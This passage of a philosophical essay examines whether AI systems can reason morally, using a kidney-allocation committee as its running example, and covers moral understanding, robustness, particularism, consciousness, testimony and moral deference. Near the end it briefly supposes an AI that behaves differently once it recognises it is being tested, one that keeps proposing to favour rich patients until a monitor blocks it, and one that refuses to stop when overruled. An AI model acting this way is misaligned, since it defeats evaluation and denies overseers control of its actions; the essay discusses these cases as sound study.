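- follow another person's explanation of why the older patient should get the kidney;
- explain it in their own words;
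- conclude, from the facts about urgency, that he should (or probably should) get it;
- draw the corresponding conclusion about the bed from the facts about those two patients;
- give the right explanation when told only that he should get the kidney;
- give the right explanation when told only who should get the bed.

Sound moral reasoning requires more than knowing the right answer. If a trustworthy colleague tells a new committee member that the older man should get the kidney, the new member may know this without knowing why. Hills also distinguishes knowing why from understanding why. The new member could learn that urgency is the reason, repeat this accurately to the families, and still have no idea what to do about the bed. Hills quotes an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about a man called Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism. He recognises blatant cases and can sometimes see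 subtler ones when someone explains them, but he is bad at recognising new ones for himself. He can partly follow an explanation, but he largely can't apply it to new cases.

Hills compares understanding to know-how, such as knowing how to swim, which people usually acquire through practice rather than by being told. An AI could therefore have the sentence "urgency matters because she can wait and he cannot" in its training data and still lack understanding. As far as anyone can tell from its answers, it could also have all six abilities, because each involves following, giving or drawing out an explanation.

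On Hills's definition, nobody can understand why a claim is true unless it is true. If a kidney should go to the younger of two patients, an AI cannot understand why it should go to the older one, however well it explains that choice. This makes moral understanding hard to establish when reasonable people disagree. Testers could still check whether the AI follows the explanations on both sides and applies each one consistently to deciding who gets an intensive-care bed, which would show most of the same skills without settling who is right.

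Other philosophers dispute Hills's account, and many think that understanding why something is wrong is simply knowing why it is wrong. Hills replies that someone can learn an ordinary fact by being told it, but usually needs practice to gain understanding. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* proposes instead that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that the abilities Hills lists leave out the importance of first-hand experience. A former dialysis patient may understand what six years of waiting does to a person even if she explains it badly. On this view, fluent explanation matters less, and an AI's lack of experience may matter more. The disagreement is still open, and Dishaw (2024) argues in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that the literature has mostly assumed, without discussing it directly, that moral understanding means understanding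 why some moral claim is true.

### Robustness

Carrying a reason over to a similar case requires knowing which differences between the cases matter. A judgement is robust if it stays the same when morally irrelevant details change and responds when relevant ones do. We can write a judgement as J(R, I), where R stands for the relevant features of a case and I for the irrelevant ones. In the kidney case, let J be positive when the AI favours the older patient, negative when it favours the younger, and further from zero the stronger the preference. Robustness then requires two things:

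- **Invariance:** J(R, I) = J(R, I′) for any irrelevant features I and I′.
- **Responsiveness:** if changing R to R′ strengthens the older patient's claim relative to the younger's, then J(R′, I) ≥ J(R, I), and J changes from negative to positive if the change is large enough to give him the better claim. The reverse holds when his claim weakens.

The order of the files is morally irrelevant, so swapping them should make no difference. The daughter's test result is relevant. If she turns out to be a match, the AI's judgement should shift towards the younger patient, probably far enough to favour them. Smaller changes need not alter the recommendation. If the doctors reduce their estimate for the younger patient from twenty-five extra years to twenty-four, an AI can reasonably keep its recommendation.

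An AI needs both invariance to irrelevant changes and sensitivity to relevant ones. An AI that always recommends the older patient for a kidney transplant is perfectly invariant, but it would still recommend him if a blood test showed that his body would reject the kidney.

An LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, so testers have to compare probabilities. Suppose an AI recommends the older man in 90 out of 100 runs when his file comes first, and in 60 out of 100 when it comes second. He is the most common choice in both orders, but the order changes his chance of being recommended by 30 percentage points. An AI that chose each patient half the time in both orders would not violate invariance, and an even split may be appropriate when the patients' claims are equally strong. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* describes an online kidney exercise that let participants flip a coin instead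 of choosing a patient.

The definition doesn't specify which features belong in R, and deciding that is itself a moral question. In preliminary surveys described in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, nearly all participants agreed that urgency, waiting time and the likelihood of success should affect who gets a kidney. The vast majority said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. Participants disagreed about mental health, criminal records, and whether a patient has children or elderly relatives to care for.

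Suppose an AI recommending which of two patients should receive a kidney switches to the younger patient when it learns that she has three children. Testers who think children are irrelevant would count the switch as a failure of invariance, but if children are relevant, responsiveness may require the switch, and an AI that ignored them could fail instead. The testers cannot interpret the result without deciding whether parents have a stronger claim to a kidney, and *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* acknowledges that no survey can settle that question.

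Even when people agree on which features are relevant, those features can be hard to separate from irrelevant ones. A patient's postcode looks irrelevant, but it may indicate how quickly she can reach the hospital. It also correlates with race and wealth, so using it may introduce bias indirectly. Similarly, changing a patient's age in a test case usually changes the number of years she stands to gain. Whether a feature is relevant can also depend on the rest of the case. Many people think that having five dependent children strengthens a patient's claim, but that this may count for little or nothing if the patient has a conviction for child abuse.

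### Can principles capture morality?

If relevance varies with context in this way, a list of moral rules may never be complete. Philosophers called generalists hold that morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, a prominent view is that the relevant considerations cannot be codified.

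The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes between two kinds of moral principle: standards, which explain why actions are right or wrong, and guides, which help people decide what to do. By analogy, "buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to an investor. Someone could therefore believe that morality has an ultimate standard and still think a hospital committee would decide badly if it tried to apply that standard.

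The best-known argument for particularism starts from holism about reasons, which the philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends. According to holism, a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, a remark's humour is often a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive. Philosophers call the offensiveness in such a case a defeater. An enabler is a background condition that a reason needs to count, such as an audience that will appreciate the joke. In the kidney case, the conviction for child abuse would be a defeater if it meant that the children gave no reason to favour their parent. Particularists conclude that rules such as "dependants strengthen a patient's claim" are unreliable, because any consideration could lose its force in some context.

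Generalists reply that the exceptions may follow rules too. For example, "Dependants strengthen a patient's claim unless the patient has abused them" is a principle consistent with holism. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that held would be "cosmic accidents". But holism is only the view that a reason's force can vary, and it could vary in a pattern, so the generalists seem right that holism alone does not establish particularism.

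Particularists also appeal to how people judge new cases. John McDowell, who influenced many of them, held that people who know what to do know it by seeing the situation in a distinctive way, without applying universal principles. An experienced transplant nurse may see at once which patient has the stronger claim without being able to state a rule. Generalists respond that people can also see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules. Some add that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless a limited number of reasons, enablers and defeaters worked in regular ways. Critics reply that people gain knowledge in other fields without principles, and that this argument assumes more moral wisdom than anyone has.

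If the generalists are right, developers could in principle write down the correct standards and check an AI's verdicts against them, which would help a hospital that has to justify its decisions to families. The developers would still have to know which standards are correct, and applying them might be very difficult. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* points out that a computer told to bring about the best consequences would need to know how each option affects everyone in the long run. A list of duties, like the one the philosopher W. D. Ross proposed in 1930, avoids this problem but gives the computer no way to decide when duties conflict.

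If the particularists are right, any fixed code will eventually give a wrong verdict, so a system that learns from many varied cases is more promising than one that applies rules. But its reliability would be harder to establish. Success on a thousand kidney cases would be weaker evidence about the next one, which might contain a defeater nobody had thought of. Testers would also have to decide what was relevant in each case, instead of fixing R once for all cases.

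Correct verdicts would not show which side is right. Both sides generally accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, so in theory an enormous table could match every possible description of a case to the correct verdict. Both deny that such a table would amount to a set of moral principles, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. A trained network might approximate part of the table without containing any principle that a person could read or use.

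Galatolo and colleagues propose a moral assistant along particularist lines. Given a description of a dilemma, the model works out the available actions and their likely consequences. It also derives precepts for that situation from abstract values, such as fairness or loyalty, and checks the consequences against these precepts. In the kidney case, fairness might become "do not penalise the younger patient because her doctor referred her late", which would not apply to a patient referred on time. The design is only moderately particularist because the model uses the same list of values in every situation, whereas Dancy doubts that even the justice of an action must always count in its favour.

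Richard Holton suggests an intermediate position, which reads "lying is wrong" as "if an action is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one in the circumstances. On this approach, a machine needs principles and the ability to recognise when something else in the case overrides them. This seems the safest assumption for a hospital. The hospital can prohibit the use of race and require a compatible blood type without claiming that its rules settle every choice between two patients. It can also investigate any recommendation that breaks a rule without assuming that the rule must be right.

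### Reasoning well and acting well

Galatolo and colleagues point out that an AI does not have to be an ethical agent to give valid moral advice, because an argument's validity does not depend on its source. A selfish doctor can correctly explain why the older patient should get the kidney, and the committee can act on the explanation. Giving such advice therefore requires the six capacities but not the disposition to behave well.

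How much an AI needs each of the six capacities depends on its role. An AI that only supplies considerations has to notice facts, see what reasons they give and recognise what is missing. The committee can do most of the weighing, but the AI needs some ability to weigh considerations too, or it might bury the daughter's test among two hundred minor points. An AI that recommends a patient has to reach a verdict that fits the weighing and respond properly when the committee argues back.

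An AI that acts needs further capacities. It has to recognise a moral choice even when nobody has asked it a moral question. An agent that updates a waiting list overnight might remove a patient for missing an appointment without checking whether she was in intensive care at the time. The AI also has to carry out what its reasoning recommends.

When an AI can act, accepting a decision is also different from changing its mind. If the committee overrules an AI that controls the allocation without giving a reason, the AI should comply, because the committee has the authority to decide. Refusing to stop would be acting badly even if the AI's reasoning was sound. But the AI shouldn't start claiming that the committee's choice was right, because even an adviser that gives in under pressure has reasoned badly.

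Hills holds that to act well, a person must also be guided by the reasons that make the action right. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to has done the right thing, but in her view his action lacks moral worth. Moral worth affects how we assess the shopkeeper, but not whether the customer gets the right change.

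## Must the AI be conscious or answerable for what it says?

Some philosophers think that moral decisions and advice, unlike giving change, require more than the right result. They hold that a machine cannot properly contribute unless it can act for the right reasons, feel, or answer for what it says. An AI might notice the daughter's offer of a kidney, weigh it sensibly and recommend the right patient without meeting any of these conditions.

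### Acting for the right reasons

The demand for the right reasons comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners often object that such weapons could not comply with the laws of war, for example because they would confuse civilians with soldiers. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), engineers might fix that problem, so Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted objections that would still hold if they did.

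One objection from Purves and colleagues is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so nobody can program it into a machine. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that this is a problem with one way of programming machines. LLMs strengthen this reply because they don't follow a moral rulebook. Purves and colleagues were thinking of narrow systems that could choose targets but couldn't hold a conversation.

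In their other objection, they grant that the machine makes every decision a good soldier would make, but argue that it still doesn't act for the reasons that make those decisions right, because it cannot take anything to be a reason. Taking a fact as a reason means, on one account, having something like a belief that it counts in favour of an action and, on another, finding it salient when you think about the action. They deny that a machine can do either. They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier, who cannot appreciate moral reasons, and to a soldier who fights in a just war out of racial hatred. We are uneasy about sending either man to war, even if he kills only legitimate targets.

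Purves and colleagues don't think this settles the matter, since weapons that made far fewer mistakes than people might still be preferable. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They add that such a landmine would be better in another respect, since it would spare civilians.

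The soldier examples combine two worries. We distrust the racist partly because we expect him to commit crimes when nobody is watching. If we suppose he never would, most of our remaining objection is a judgement about him. A bad motive doesn't make an argument for the older patient unsound, as with the selfish doctor's explanation, but it gives the committee a reason to check whether the speaker has left something out.

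### The case for requiring feeling

Philosophers use "phenomenal consciousness" for experience that feels like something to the one who has it, such as pain. Sentience usually means the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Both differ from access consciousness, which only means that information is available for memory and reasoning.

Himma begins *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* by explaining what it is to act. Dogs act, but a tree growing leaves does not. People are also rational agents, because they can deliberate on reasons. According to Semler, Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. If so, an unconscious AI cannot deliberate, and its producing a recommendation is more like a tree growing a leaf than a person making a decision.

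Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes the case in more detail. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and insult people just as we do, without ever feeling guilt or sympathy. Véliz argues that it would not be a moral agent, and her argument has three main steps:

- To understand what it means to hurt someone, one must know from experience what pain is like.
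- A being that feels nothing cannot value anything. Its "values" are at most items on a list with numbers attached.
- A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons or be accountable for what it does.

Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Véliz doesn't require experience of every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what pain is. Véliz also argues that intelligence alone doesn't produce moral agency, citing psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and able to discuss moral arguments but lack moral emotions.

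Part of this argument is dated. Véliz wrote that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only reprogram it. That was true of her examples, such as software that finds vulnerable people to recruit for poor-quality colleges. But an LLM often changes its recommendation when a user gives it a reason, although this doesn't show that it has understood the reason.

Véliz also predicts that an unfeeling machine will only ever follow proxies for morality. A robot instructed not to make people cry will act wrongly when a child needs a vaccination, and programmers cannot foresee every exception. Performance tests can help assess this prediction, but not her deeper claim that even a machine that never acted wrongly would lack understanding.

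### Semler's four capacities

Semler takes four capacities that moral agency seems to require and argues that a being could have each of them without phenomenal consciousness. She accepts that access consciousness is necessary.

On the standard theory, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. A traveller can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher can want a marker for writing on the board without any feeling of wanting. Some theories define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire.

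A moral agent needs concepts such as wrongness, pain and promising. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares "morally wrong" to "red". A blind person with a device that identifies light frequencies could say which things are red, but would miss some of what the word means to sighted people. He argues that someone without moral emotions would likewise miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that the blind person still has the concept, and that nobody possesses any concept completely. We think about other people's pain without feeling it. A being could work out its obligations if it knew that people want to avoid pain, how pain affects them, and that causing it is bad.

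Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing morally relevant features, treating them as reasons, and letting them guide the decision. The kidney case already required all three. Véliz holds that an agent must feel the pull of such reasons. Semler answers that people often decide without strong feelings or against them, and that fear and self-interest can mislead them. If we learned that someone had made good decisions without any feelings, we would not conclude that she had ignored the reasons.

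**Moral understanding.** Hills's list of six abilities does not mention feeling. Some philosophers add that understanding requires affective empathy (sharing another person's feelings) as well as cognitive empathy (knowing what those feelings are). They cite psychopaths, who tend to have only the cognitive kind. Semler suggests that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that other deficits, such as poor self-control, may explain their failings. She also argues that experience contributes less to understanding than it seems to. Having been sad does not enable someone to understand depression, and we know why it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we have no idea what its pain is like.

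One objection is that a being with all four capacities could know what is right and not care. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the view that people act only for their own pleasure, so moral motivation need not come from an expected feeling. A being without feelings could still want others to do well.

The main weakness of Semler's argument is that nearly all its examples involve conscious people. The man who has never been a refugee, for instance, has at least been afraid. Véliz can therefore say that these people all have the basic acquaintance with pleasure and pain that she thinks understanding requires. Semler concedes that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness and that this part of the argument is somewhat speculative. Semler's claim is that defenders of the requirement now have to explain what the basic acquaintance adds. That seems a fair demand,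 but it leaves open whether moral understanding requires consciousness.

The hospital committee doesn't have to settle whether a moral agent must be able to feel. If Semler is right, an AI could in principle be a full moral agent without feeling anything, so it wouldn't need feelings merely to give advice. If Véliz is right, the AI cannot be a moral agent, but it can still draw on what dialysis patients have written about their exhaustion and argue that six years of it strengthens the older man's claim. Its lack of experience might cause mistakes. For instance, it might take "tolerating dialysis well" at face value, where a former patient would ask what the man's evenings are like. The committee can look for such errors of fact or emphasis.

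### Standing behind a claim

An AI that reasoned well might still be unable to take responsibility for its conclusions. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that such an AI cannot give testimony. They build on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making an assertion is an action. Someone who says that a pipe is made entirely of copper commits herself to other claims, such as that it conducts electricity, to defending them if challenged, and to acting accordingly. A two-year-old who says that the house is on fire, without understanding that this means getting out, hasn't really asserted it.

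Sparrow and Flenady add the widely held view that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible. It follows that a machine cannot assert anything, and they conclude that its output gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything unless a person accepts responsibility for it. They call this the testimony gap. The better-known responsibility gap arises when a machine does harm and we cannot fairly blame anyone. The two gaps often occur together. An AI that only lists targets, which soldiers then routinely attack, raises much the same problem as one that fires the weapons.

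Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" reliably at red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from an instrument, but the parrot hasn't judged that anything is red. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like the squawk until a suitable person, such as a designer or regulator, vouches for them. If someone then disputes an output, whoever vouched for it has to justify relying on the machine, and "the machine said so" is only an excuse.

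Sparrow and Flenady also remark that ChatGPT could say that red things are coloured, but could neither stop at a red light nor be responsible for failing to. Responsibility still separates people from machines, but the ability to stop no longer does, since Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, already describes robots controlled by language models.

They concede that a person may be able to vouch for a machine without a full explanation of how it works, if someone with a record of sound judgement has observed over time that it is reliable. Reliability is easy enough to observe in a machine that types blood, but for a machine that recommends patients, the observer would have to know which recommendations were right.

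Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, had already given a reason for doubt that is specific to ethics. In Sparrow's example, Adam's father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. To decide what to do, Adam installs an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. He follows its suggestion and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish, although nobody would call a man foolish for using an app to calculate his mortgage payments or for trusting a good mechanic. Unlike a mortgage calculation, which anyone could do for him, Adam's decision remains his own, as will any remorse he feels about it.

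Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, argues that the weight of moral advice depends partly on the adviser's life and character. Some people have "something to say" about a subject because of what they have lived through and how seriously they speak. A sentiment that is profound coming from them can be banal when printed on a tea towel. He argues that machines have no moral authority because they have no life that could show they understand what is at stake, and no face and body that would let us tell wisdom from glibness.

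Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability* summarises part of Sparrow's argument as saying that no AI application has body language, facial expressions or tone of voice. Developers can imitate all three, so this claim is weak on its own. Sparrow's better point is that we could not tell whether anything lay behind the imitation.

### An anonymous note

Suppose the committee is about to choose the younger patient because she has three children. Just before the vote, the chair finds an unsigned note pointing out that last month the committee refused to count another patient's children, reasoning that parents have no stronger claim than anyone else. Unless the two cases differ in some relevant way, the committee must either disregard the children tonight or admit that it was wrong last month.

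The members can check the minutes and look for a difference between the cases. If the writer has described the minutes correctly and nobody can find a difference, the argument is sound and the committee has to respond to it, whether the writer is a surgeon, a relative with a grudge or a language model.

Sparrow and Flenady could reply that a person has accepted responsibility after all, because whichever member raises the point in the meeting has to defend it. That's true, but she is vouching for an argument she has checked, not for the machine. She would have the same duty if she had thought of the argument herself. Sparrow and Flenady also hold that AI outputs have no conceptual content, so the note would, strictly speaking, mean nothing if an AI had written it. Even if that is right and the readers supply all the meaning, they can still check what they have understood.

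Sparrow accepts part of this, saying that theoretical advice, such as an explanation of how to calculate expected benefits, has value "independent of its source", though he complains that it often fails to move people. But if a sound argument fails to move the committee, the committee is at fault. The tea towel is a poor comparison because it offers a sentiment without an argument. Adam's mistake was adopting a verdict without thinking about it. If he had used the app to find considerations he had missed and then made up his own mind, there would be much less to criticise.

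Now suppose the note says only "Give it to the older man." The members have nothing to check, so they would want to know who wrote it, what the writer knew, how good the writer's past judgements were, and whether the writer would defend this one. Without answers, they should give the note almost no weight. They should treat an AI's verdict without reasons the same way unless somebody has good evidence that the AI is reliable. When such evidence justifies deference is a separate question.

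Most advice falls between these two notes. An AI might argue that the younger patient can wait because people with her blood type usually get another offer within a year. The members can follow the reasoning, but they have to look up the waiting times or take the AI's word for them. If the AI adds that urgency should outweigh years of life in this case, they can compare that with their own view, but they have no record to consult.

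Checking what the AI wrote will not reveal what it left out, such as the daughter's offer of a kidney. Checking also takes time, and a committee with ten minutes per case may have to trust much of what it reads. The AI's reliability therefore matters even when it gives arguments, though it matters less the more the committee can check. Motive, feeling and life history matter to the contribution's worth only as evidence of that reliability.

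### Judging an AI by its conduct

Some philosophers go further and argue that observable conduct is enough to qualify an AI for a role. Brophy assumes that LLMs have no consciousness, understanding or moral agency, and leaves the blame for their mistakes with designers, companies or regulators. He proposes ten criteria for using them where their behaviour has moral consequences, and illustrates them with a driverless bus:

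| Criterion | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Stay within the range of ethically defensible human responses |
| Context sensitivity | Adjust to the relevant social and cultural circumstances |
| Normative integrity | Apply its stated values consistently and resist bias |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge uncertainty and reasonable disagreement |
| Systemic resilience | Keep behaving well under attack or stress |
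| Trustworthiness | Give people good grounds for relying on it, mainly by meeting the other criteria |
| Corrigibility | Change in response to correction |
| Partial transparency | Give useful, if incomplete, insight into its decisions |
| Functional autonomy | Handle complex tasks without constant supervision |
| Moral imagination | Respond well to new problems and criticise bad norms |

Brophy considers the objection that this is "moral fakery". He replies that people also often reach a verdict by intuition and find reasons afterwards, and that safe and fair behaviour is what matters in high-stakes settings. He is even willing to accept what he calls sound confabulation, a good justification that does not describe how the AI reached its decision.

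The anonymous note supports Brophy up to a point, since where an argument came from doesn't affect whether it is sound. But Brophy also wants explanations to help people find faults in the system, and a confabulated explanation is a poor guide to them. If the AI chose the older man because his file came second, and then gave a good argument based on how urgent his case was, the committee can use that argument to justify tonight's decision but not to predict how the AI will choose in later cases.

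Two of Brophy's criteria, moral concordance and moral imagination, can also conflict. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Brophy notes that an AI trained on texts from that period might condemn Huck, and that moral imagination should lead it to approve. If testers measured moral concordance by the norms of the time, they would mark that approval as an error, as they would the abolitionists' opposition to slavery.

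Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, apply a similar approach to acting for the right reasons. Rawls required citizens to act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. On their reading, he wanted to exclude people who cooperate only while it suits them and would stop as soon as the balance of power shifted. If so, citizens need a commitment that holds in a wide range of circumstances, and a being without feelings could have one. Testers could place an AI in simulated votes, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and see whether it applied the same principles. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that nobody could run such experiments on people, and that Kant thought we can never be certain even of our own motives.

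Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe this as part of a general normative competence, the capacity to form judgements and limit one's actions in light of many moral norms. They think the most advanced models already show considerable competence of this kind. This is a useful standard for a hospital, but it doesn't fully answer Purves and colleagues. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would allow mechanisms such as a monitor that blocks an AI's unacceptable proposals. An AI that kept proposing to favour rich patients, and was blocked every time, would behave consistently well without acting for the right reasons in any ordinary sense.

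They also suggest examining a model's internal workings to see whether the principles influence its decisions. That would distinguish the blocked AI from a better one, even if their final conduct might not. They acknowledge that conduct in tests is also limited as evidence, because an AI may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards.

### Blame, rights and standing

Behdadi and Munthe propose that philosophers ask how far to include machines in practices that normally assume the participants are moral agents, instead of arguing about whether machines really are. This approach suits the hospital, because conditions that matter little for the quality of an argument can matter a great deal for other parts of the hospital's work.

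If a patient dies after a careless recommendation, the family will want someone to answer for it. Véliz argues that punishing a machine that feels nothing would be a mere show, and that blaming it would let the people who built and used it escape responsibility. The hospital therefore needs an answerable person, however well the AI reasons, and it has to choose that person fairly. Sparrow and Flenady warn that we may hold people responsible for outputs they had no way to verify. This could happen to a junior doctor who signs the form at the end of a ten-minute meeting. Answerability therefore depends mainly on how the hospital organises the decision, and a more capable AI would not provide it.

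Consciousness bears more directly on what people owe to the AI. If an AI could suffer, people would have a reason not to make it suffer, even if its advice about kidneys was bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI could also have moral standing without being sentient. In Rawls's political theory, a person is a being with a sense of justice and a conception of its own good, and they say an AI without feelings could in principle have both. It could then make valid claims on its own behalf, though these might differ greatly from a human's. They don't think current systems qualify. An AI might also have the normative competence to advise on a kidney without having a conception of its own good, so the committee can take its arguments seriously without giving it a vote.

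The strongest case for an additional requirement applies to AIs that make moral decisions. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that existing AI systems lack the mental states needed for intentional action. She concludes that handing them a moral decision is wrong even if their outputs are accurate, because doing so replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. She also holds that an AI without consciousness could not fill certain roles in the moral community even if it were a full moral agent. For example, a family might reasonably want people who know what it is like to lose someone to decide who gets a donated kidney. Neither argument gives the people deciding a reason to ignore a sound point just because an AI raised it.

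## When may people rely on an AI's moral judgement?

A committee relies on an AI's moral judgement when it accepts the AI's verdict without knowing the reasons, rather than checking the AI's argument for itself. Philosophers call this moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it. They debated deference between people long before chatbots existed.

### Deferring about meat and about X-rays

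In an example from Hills, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. The friend is normally trustworthy, so Eleanor believes it. Many philosophers find this odd, though they wouldn't find it odd if she accepted a radiologist's reading of her X-ray. They call it pure deference, because Eleanor takes her friend's word for the moral verdict and not for some fact, such as how farmers keep pigs.

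Hills thinks Eleanor's deference is odd because she lacks understanding. If a waiter offers her oysters, she can't tell whether her friend's verdict covers them. A patient with pneumonia doesn't have this problem, since the antibiotics will work whether or not she understands the diagnosis. McGrath (2026), in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, argues that the deference is odd because it keeps Eleanor from doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. If she gives up meat, she will be doing it because her friend said so and not for the sake of the animals.

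Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that such examples are unrepresentative, because people take moral advice all the time. In one of her cases, an engaged couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards the wedding. They may be unsure about this even if they know that the parents would agree. Asking the friend seems sensible, because the couple would gain from a "yes" and the friend would not. Sliwa compares them to a doctor who asks a colleague to read an X-ray because the patient is her friend and she is hoping for good news. People also differ in skill. Someone who grew up with many siblings may be better at noticing unfairness, much as a radiologist learns from experience which blotches are signs of disease.

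Sliwa thinks something other than deference troubles us in the cases where deference seems odd. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child already had a moral failing before he called. In Eleanor's case, controversy probably explains much of the oddness. Informed people disagree about eating meat, so one friend's word is weak evidence. A patient would be equally rash to accept one doctor's word on a diagnosis that specialists disagreed about.

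McShane (2019) argues in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony* that moral and non-moral testimony do not differ in principle in how they justify a hearer's belief. Some philosophers think that a hearer needs independent evidence of the speaker's reliability, while others think that a hearer may trust a speaker unless there is reason for doubt. Neither standard refers to the subject of the testimony, and McShane argues that both support treating moral testimony like any other.

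McShane could be right without Hills or McGrath being wrong, since Eleanor might know from her friend's word that eating meat is wrong and still not understand why. Hills and McGrath object mostly to what deference does to the person who defers, but in the hospital the patients have the most to lose. A patient would presumably rather have the right decision from a committee that deferred than the wrong decision from one that thought for itself. The committee still needs to understand why a decision is right, because it owes the families an explanation and will have other cases to decide. Hills and McGrath therefore give the hospital a reason to seek understanding as well as verdicts, but not a reason to reject a verdict from a source it knows to be reliable.

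### The credentials problem

It is hard to know whether a source of moral verdicts is reliable. Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that the people who need a moral expert cannot identify one, a difficulty called the credentials problem. Only non-experts need a moral expert's advice, and they cannot tell whether advice on a hard case is correct.

*Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) distinguishes two conditions for filling the role of moral expert. The epistemic condition requires the person to know much more about morality than ordinary people, who already know that lying and breaking promises are usually wrong. The testimonial condition requires that others be justified in trusting what the person tells them. Someone can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, an AI might judge kidney cases superbly even though the committee has no good reason to believe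 it.

Laypeople who can't read X-rays can still see which patients recover, and a biopsy may later confirm or refute the diagnosis. A committee that gives a kidney to an older patient because his need is more urgent has no comparable way to check its moral judgement. If the younger patient dies while waiting, the committee learns that someone misjudged how long she could wait, but not whether urgency should have outweighed years of life.

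Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, don't think the problem is insurmountable and suggest consulting several advisers, as patients do when doctors disagree. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each adviser is right 80% of the time. If two advisers make mistakes independently and they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. If one adviser is in effect a copy of the other, the probability stays at 80%. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

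Rodríguez-López and Rueda also point out that nobody is a complete layperson in morality. A committee member may recognise a good argument that she would never have thought of. This is the most promising suggestion, but it works by making trust less necessary, because a member who sees for herself that the argument is good is no longer deferring to the AI.

Another suggestion is to check how often an adviser has answered moral questions correctly. The committee could start with easy questions and reject any AI that would give kidneys to the richest patients. Passing would show much less than failing, because an adviser can be right about every easy case and wrong about the hard ones, where the committee wants help. Consistency is easier to test in an AI than in a person, because a hospital can give it the same thousand cases twice, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

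### Designs for an artificial moral advisor

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that people consult on what they ought to do. Proposed designs differ in how much trust they require. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) begins with the most demanding. Dietrich expected machines to become so much better than people at moral reasoning that they should eventually take over from us. Gips suggested more modestly that machines might guide human decisions because they are consistent and impartial.

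The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an AI advisor that works from a moral framework the user has chosen. Moral experts program basic filters in advance so that nobody can configure the system to give immoral advice. The advisor also monitors the user and the surroundings for anything that might distort judgement. For example, it might warn the hospital committee that it is two in the morning and that the chair has favoured the last four patients from his own town.

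Besides the risk of an echo chamber, Landes and colleagues see a risk that users will think their moral work is over once they have configured the system. If its advice later conflicts with what they value, users can obey or refuse, but they may not understand how the advice follows from their framework. If the system breaks down, they are no better at moral judgement than before they had it, and they may be worse. Landes and colleagues call this moral deskilling and compare it to how people lose some of their ability to find their way when they rely on satellite navigation. There is direct evidence for the loss in navigation, but it is extended to morality by analogy.

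They call systems that issue directives "authority machines" and argue for "inspiration machines", which help users make up their own minds. In their example, a man who wants a friend to know that it is raining can either tell her or point at the window. She learns the same thing either way, but if he tells her, her knowledge depends on his being trustworthy. An adviser that points things out doesn't even need to know the subject. For example, a colleague's running joke that a biologist has botched her statistics could lead her to find a real mistake.

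Such an adviser largely avoids the credentials problem, for the same reason the committee could act on the anonymous note. Users must still think the adviser is worth listening to. Landes and colleagues admit that designers must keep users from either obeying the system or ignoring it.

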